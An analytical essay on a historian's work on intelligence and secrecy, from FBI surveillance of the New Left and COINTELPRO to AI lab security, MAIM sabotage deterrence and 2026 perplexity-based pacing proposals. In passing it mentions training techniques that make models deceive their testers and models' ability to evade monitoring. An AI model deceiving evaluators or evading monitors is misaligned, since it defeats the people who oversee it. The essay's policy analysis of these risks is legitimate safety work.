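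How much this changes the history depends on what the ties were. An activist who met North Vietnamese diplomats might have been discussing prisoners of war, accepting money or taking instructions. An FBI agent who knew only that the meeting had happened could not tell which. If the agent ignored it, a foreign service might recruit someone unnoticed. If the agent assumed the worst, the bureau would end up spying on citizens for their opinions. With little outside oversight, the second mistake was the safer one for the agent's career, much as overclassifying is safer for an official than releasing something dangerous. (Arnold later found a similar problem in how states might misjudge a rival's progress in AI.)

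Foreign contacts also do not prove foreign control. The CIA searched for foreign direction of the antiwar movement under Presidents Johnson and Nixon, and told both that it had found no substantial evidence. This finding is compatible with Arnold's thesis, which concerns ties that the FBI perceived as potential threats. But those ties would not justify treating the movement as an arm of a foreign government.

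According to its description, the book seeks to understand the bureau's conduct "on its own terms" rather than defend it. That distinction is harder to maintain than to state. Fragmentary intelligence can explain why the FBI opened an investigation, and can sometimes justify one. It does much less to justify COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret programs to disrupt domestic political groups, which included some 285 actions against the New Left. Forging a letter to break up a campus group was not a way to find out whether Cuba had recruited anyone.

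In *There's Something Happening Here*, the sociologist David Cunningham used more than 12,000 previously classified documents to study these programs, focusing on repression. He described attempts to neutralize political targets on both the right and the left. He suggested that these attempts may have reflected a continuing mission to restrict legal dissent, and did not attribute them to the personal obsessions of J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director.

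Arnold and Cunningham could both be right, because the FBI could have had real leads about Cuba and also wanted to crush the New Left. But Cunningham's comparison limits how much the leads can explain. The FBI also ran a COINTELPRO against the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, though nobody thought Cuba was behind the Klan. So the bureau was willing to disrupt domestic groups without a foreign connection. To show that intelligence drove its treatment of the New Left, one would want evidence that agents acted after receiving particular reports and left people alone when the reports came to nothing.

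FBI files are good evidence of what the bureau believed but less reliable on what activists did, since informants can exaggerate and Hoover's agents knew what he expected them to find. Martin's complaint about trusting official claims would apply to the book if it relied on the files for the activists' conduct without checking them against other sources, such as Cuban or Vietnamese records and the activists' own papers.

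The public learned about COINTELPRO from a leak. In March 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies to newspapers. They couldn't have known exactly what the files would show, so they would have failed a test that required strong evidence before taking anything. But they could read the files before mailing them, so they might have passed a test applied at the point of disclosure. Arnold's tests are more defensible when applied at that point, because often nobody can prove the worst abuses without first seeing the documents.

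### The El Salvador White Paper

Arnold has also written about a case in which the government published intelligence and exaggerated its certainty. In February 1981 the Reagan administration issued a White Paper on the civil war in El Salvador. It claimed to present "definitive evidence" that the Soviet Union, Cuba and their allies were secretly giving military support to the guerrillas, according to the text in The Christian Science Monitor's *US white paper on El Salvador*. The evidence came from captured guerrilla documents and weapons, and the government said intelligence reports corroborated it. That June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Jon Glassman, the State Department official most responsible for the paper, had acknowledged that the analysts who translated and interpreted the documents made mistakes and guessed.

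VCU lists Arnold's article "Foreign Communist Involvement in El Salvador's War: The White Paper Reconsidered" as forthcoming in the *Journal of Cold War Studies*. It is not among the articles in the Davis Center's *KGB and CIA in Journal of Cold War Studies, Spring 2026*. Any reassessment will have to separate whether the administration was right about foreign involvement in the war from whether its evidence was definitive, as it claimed. The 1981 controversy tended to treat these as one question, but the analysts may have misread some of the documents even though Cuba and the Soviet bloc really were arming the guerrillas.

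## Protecting AI laboratories and watching rivals: the two essays of August 2025

Arnold's two essays on AI and national security both concern espionage. In War on the Rocks, he argued that American AI companies need much stronger protection from foreign spies. In AI Frontiers, he asked whether the US and China could learn enough about each other's AI projects to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

### Why transparency would not stop a spy

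The War on the Rocks essay responded to a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for a federal rule requiring leading developers to disclose their safety evaluations and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold called this a reasonable compromise at a time when Republicans wary of regulation controlled the White House and Congress. But disclosure does nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a company's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies the weights has the model and can skip the research and training behind it.

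Arnold doubts that a commercial firm can hold off a determined state, even if it has every reason to keep its work out of Chinese hands, as supporters of light regulation argue. Much of his evidence came from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy with unusual access to the labs. The report described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, Chinese parts that could provide a back door, and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption. Arnold thinks prosecutions come too late, because they catch spies who have already got in. He also pointed out that secure data centers take years to build, while models improve within months.

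This evidence is stronger for weak defenses than for actual losses. Arnold wrote that Chinese intelligence "probably" already had access to important weights and architectures, but he cited no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, though a successful theft might well stay secret. His argument also doesn't count against Amodei's rule itself. Amodei had publicly worried about Chinese industrial espionage too, and a government could require both disclosure and better security.

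### Three tiers

Arnold proposed that regulation should depend on how dangerous a model is:

- Low risk: no regulation beyond minimal disclosure, perhaps enough for civil society groups to monitor developers.
- Intermediate risk: mandatory transparency and safety evaluations, plus state-enforced secrecy for particularly sensitive assets such as weights, new algorithms and new architectures.
- High risk: "something closer to military-grade governance." The government would audit secure data centers and treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Staff would need federal vetting, security clearances and continuous training, including on insider threats.

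The vast majority of AI development would stay unregulated. A model's tier would depend on factors such as how well it can make decisions on its own and plan strategically, whether it keeps its goals when someone tries to change them, and whether it could have both civilian and military uses. A White House task force of lab executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would set the boundaries between tiers. The government would also help pay for security, which Arnold presented as a joint investment. He thought a full Manhattan Project might not be necessary.

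The plan has a timing problem that Arnold does not discuss. Most of his criteria are abilities, which a developer can't test until the model has been trained. If a model turns out to belong in the top tier, people without clearances will already have worked on it, possibly in an insecure data center. To avoid this, regulators would have to predict the tier before training, probably from the planned computing power and the results of earlier models. A cautious regulator would put too many models in the top tier.

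Arnold also doesn't explain how the new classification system would avoid the overclassification he documented in 2014. He proposes no audits of the people who classify, no schedule for releasing old secrets and no outside review. Weights need to be secret about as clearly as nuclear launch codes do, but "methods" is a much broader category. It could cover a training technique that makes models deceive their testers, which the public has good reason to know about.

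In the middle tier, Arnold requires disclosure of evaluations and secrecy for weights. He does not say whether any disclosure requirement would remain in the top tier, where the public has the most at stake. His earlier ideas would be fairly easy to apply here. For example, the government could publish the criteria for each tier and a summary of each evaluation, withhold the technical details, and regularly check whether rivals had already discovered a classified method.

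### What Congress passed

Arnold ended by supporting a bipartisan House bill from June 2025, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). It would have required the NSA's director to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting the most dangerous AI from theft. The playbook would have covered weak points at data centers and developers, the information most useful to a thief, and the level of security that would require substantial government involvement. It would also have described a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment. Arnold thought the playbook would succeed only if the NSA cooperated with the FBI's Counterintelligence Division, which the bill did not mention.

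One clause of the bill is in tension with his earlier work. Under the bill, the NSA director would consult AI developers through interviews, roundtables and expert panels, none of which would create a committee subject to FACA. Companies could therefore have advised the agency on security for their own industry without following FACA's rules on balanced membership and open meetings. Arnold's endorsement didn't mention the exemption. A panel discussing weaknesses in the labs' security would have good reason to meet in private, but it could have closed those sessions under FACA.

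Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill, *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, in November, as FedScoop reported. Neither bill had become law by early 2026. Instead, Congress put a narrower version into the annual defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observed that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had gone through the defense bill.

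*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. Unlike the House bill, the section also covers sabotage, and it has no FACA exemption. But it omits the study of a government project and the passage on vetting staff. The House bill would have required a final report to Congress within 270 days, whereas Section 6601 sets no deadline. The NSA may share the guidance at a classified level, and no company has to follow it. Even the House bill ruled out any new regulatory power, so it fell far short of Arnold's top tier.

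In October 2026 the NSA (2026) and other agencies issued practices for handling incidents related to superintelligence, a different subject from theft. The following month, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) were still urging Washington to treat lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*. Arnold had made much the same argument almost sixteen months earlier.

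### The logic of MAIM

The AI Frontiers essay is about a deterrence proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that the major powers were entering a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds.

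In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Arnold set out the reasoning in three steps:

1. A state that alone controls superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, will probably dominate the others.
2. The major powers understand this, so they watch their rivals' AI development closely.
3. A state that sees a rival making significant progress will sabotage the project. Since each side expects this, neither dares to make a bid for dominance.

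Hendrycks and colleagues described the sabotage as a series of escalating actions. A state begins with espionage and moves on to covert interference, such as degrading a training run. If that fails, it may openly attack data centers or their power plants, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles, and the final step is a broader conflict.

Arnold focused on observability, or how well one state can tell how advanced a rival's AI development is. A false positive, meaning an alarm about a threat that isn't there, could start a war. In his example, the US sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. A false negative is a failure to detect a real threat, which could let a rival win permanently. This could happen if American spies missed a powerful new model architecture.

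### Four obstacles to observation

Arnold thought MAIM relied too heavily on chips, computing power and data centers. These are relatively easy to track, but a lab can also advance through better algorithms, new architectures or more efficient use of data, which he called the "second big three". His example was DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It took much less money and infrastructure to build than comparable American models, and its developers partly credited algorithmic design. The release surprised senior US officials and many leading developers.

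In a later joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek of training R1 partly through distillation, which means using a stronger model's answers as training material. Counting chips would not have revealed this either, so Arnold's point about incomplete measures still holds. But distillation leaves traces in the records of the American companies whose models supply the answers, and a lab that relies on it is less likely to be the first to reach superintelligence. Distillation also shows a limit of his security plan, because a rival can distill a model through ordinary access without breaking into the data center.

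Another difficulty is that if a breakthrough turns into superintelligence within days, a rival may have no time to detect it, let alone respond. Fear of such a jump could itself be dangerous. Arnold described a spiral in which each government wants to attack first because it expects the other to attack at the first sign of progress. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thought a takeoff lasting months to years was more likely, which would probably give China time to notice an American lead. He accepted that a large algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China off guard, though this would be surprising given fairly steady progress so far.

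Intelligence agencies also have many places to watch. Arnold counted at least a dozen American labs building frontier models, with more in allied countries and some spread over several sites. He thought China had the easier job, because American security was lax and China's authoritarian system makes its labs harder to infiltrate. But leading Chinese companies increasingly release open models, which outsiders can examine.

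Finally, spying can cause the escalation it is meant to prevent. An agent who learns how a rival's new algorithm works has also stolen it, and the rival can't easily tell whether the purpose was to monitor or to copy. This makes Arnold's first objection harder to address. A satellite can photograph a data center, but learning about algorithms usually means infiltrating the lab or intercepting its communications. To avoid sabotage, states can also spread disinformation that understates their progress. Like the FBI agents who had only fragmentary intelligence about the New Left, analysts would have to act on information that fits several explanations.

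### How often an alarm would be right

Arnold gave no probabilities. The following numbers are an invented illustration, not his estimates. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is near the threshold of superintelligence. An agency detects 80% of real cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. Over 1,000 such situations, it would get these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
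| Rival near the threshold | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rival not near | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30%, are right. The agency is fairly good at its job, but real cases are so rare that false alarms outnumber them.

A government might still attack, even knowing that the alarm was probably false. This assumes that waiting would mean losing to a rival that really is close, and that an attack would reliably stop it. Attacking then does less expected harm than waiting if the loss would be more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless attack (95 false alarms divided by 40 real ones). Leaders who expect a victorious rival to dominate them permanently might easily think it would be.

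More indicators help if they fail for different reasons. A second alarm with the same error rates but independent errors would raise the probability to about 77%. But chip purchases and new data centers would both increase if China were building a cloud service, so an alarm based on one would add little to an alarm based on the other. This supports Arnold's proposal to track algorithms, architectures, data methods, talent and energy as well.

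Arnold wrote that MAIM "could work" once strategists fixed the gaps in observation, and he recommended starting with additional metrics and clear thresholds for action.

### The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja

In September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and mentioned Arnold by name. They agreed that poor observability and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but argued that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. In their view, states would spy on and threaten each other anyway, so the useful question is whether MAIM's measures make the situation safer. Those measures include clear escalation ladders, talks about red lines, and verification, such as checking chip locations and letting AI systems inspect data centers.

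Hendrycks had a stake in the debate. He co-wrote the MAIM proposal, is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, and founded the Center for AI Safety, which funds the publication. The reply disclosed his roles at both organizations. AI Frontiers deserves some credit for publishing a critique of its editor's proposal.

The reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from, since an agency would face the same misleading chip purchases and false alarms without MAIM. An escalation ladder also makes a false positive less dangerous, because a government that is 30% confident in an alarm can start by demanding an inspection instead of launching a strike. The reply doesn't contradict Arnold much, though, because he too wanted to keep MAIM and improve it.

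Hendrycks and Khoja did not address Arnold's point about algorithms and architectures. Checking where chips are mostly adds to what states know about things they can already see. AI inspectors might do better, since they could analyze code on site and report only whether a facility was building a dangerous model. In the original proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues called such inspectors "speculative but increasingly plausible" and said they could help in the "far future", when AI development might be less centralized. Arnold objected that states might approach superintelligence before these tools existed.

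Hendrycks and Khoja said that most projections allow months or years between fully autonomous AI research, their main red line, and superintelligence. That would leave time to respond if someone noticed the line being crossed. Delaney noted that the line is fuzzy, because labs can hand over research to AI gradually. Early sabotage, one of the steps on the ladder, can also fail as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja wanted it to show a rival that it had gone too far, but the original proposal valued covert attacks partly because they can look like ordinary training failures, and a lab that blames a software bug won't know it has been warned.

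Arnold's two essays are also in tension. Military-grade security would protect American labs but make them harder for China to observe, which would make Chinese false alarms more likely. Arnold did not discuss this tradeoff, but Delaney listed forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity, partly to give rivals more visibility, among the policies that someone who favors MAIM might support. Inspections that reveal what a facility is doing without exposing its weights could reconcile the two aims, if they worked.

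Arnold's author page on AI Frontiers lists only the August essay, with no reply to Hendrycks and Khoja. His comments on AI in Newsweek and VCU News over the following months were about chatbots and voters.

### Measuring progress in 2026

Even the companies that build AI disagree about how to measure its progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal perplexity figures and proposed using perplexity to help set shared limits on AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Under the proposal, labs would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

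Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own figures and several objections. He pointed out that the measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gave his main example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, against 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

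This resembles Arnold's complaint about chips, because progress can come from a part of the process that the chosen measure does not cover. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress comes from such a part. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier of those models. Ivanov was not sure the result would hold for the leading closed models.

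Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) gave the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text badly but be almost as useful. A government could use a similar trick to hide its progress, which is the kind of deception Arnold expected.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. So rivals can sometimes learn about each other without spying, though OpenAI and Anthropic are companies in the same country and neither has to fear that the other will bomb its data centers. Kaplan wanted labs to track, alongside perplexity, how capable a model is once fully trained, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding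 up AI research. The last is the most relevant to the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja proposed, but a foreign government would have trouble measuring it without the lab's cooperation or a source inside.
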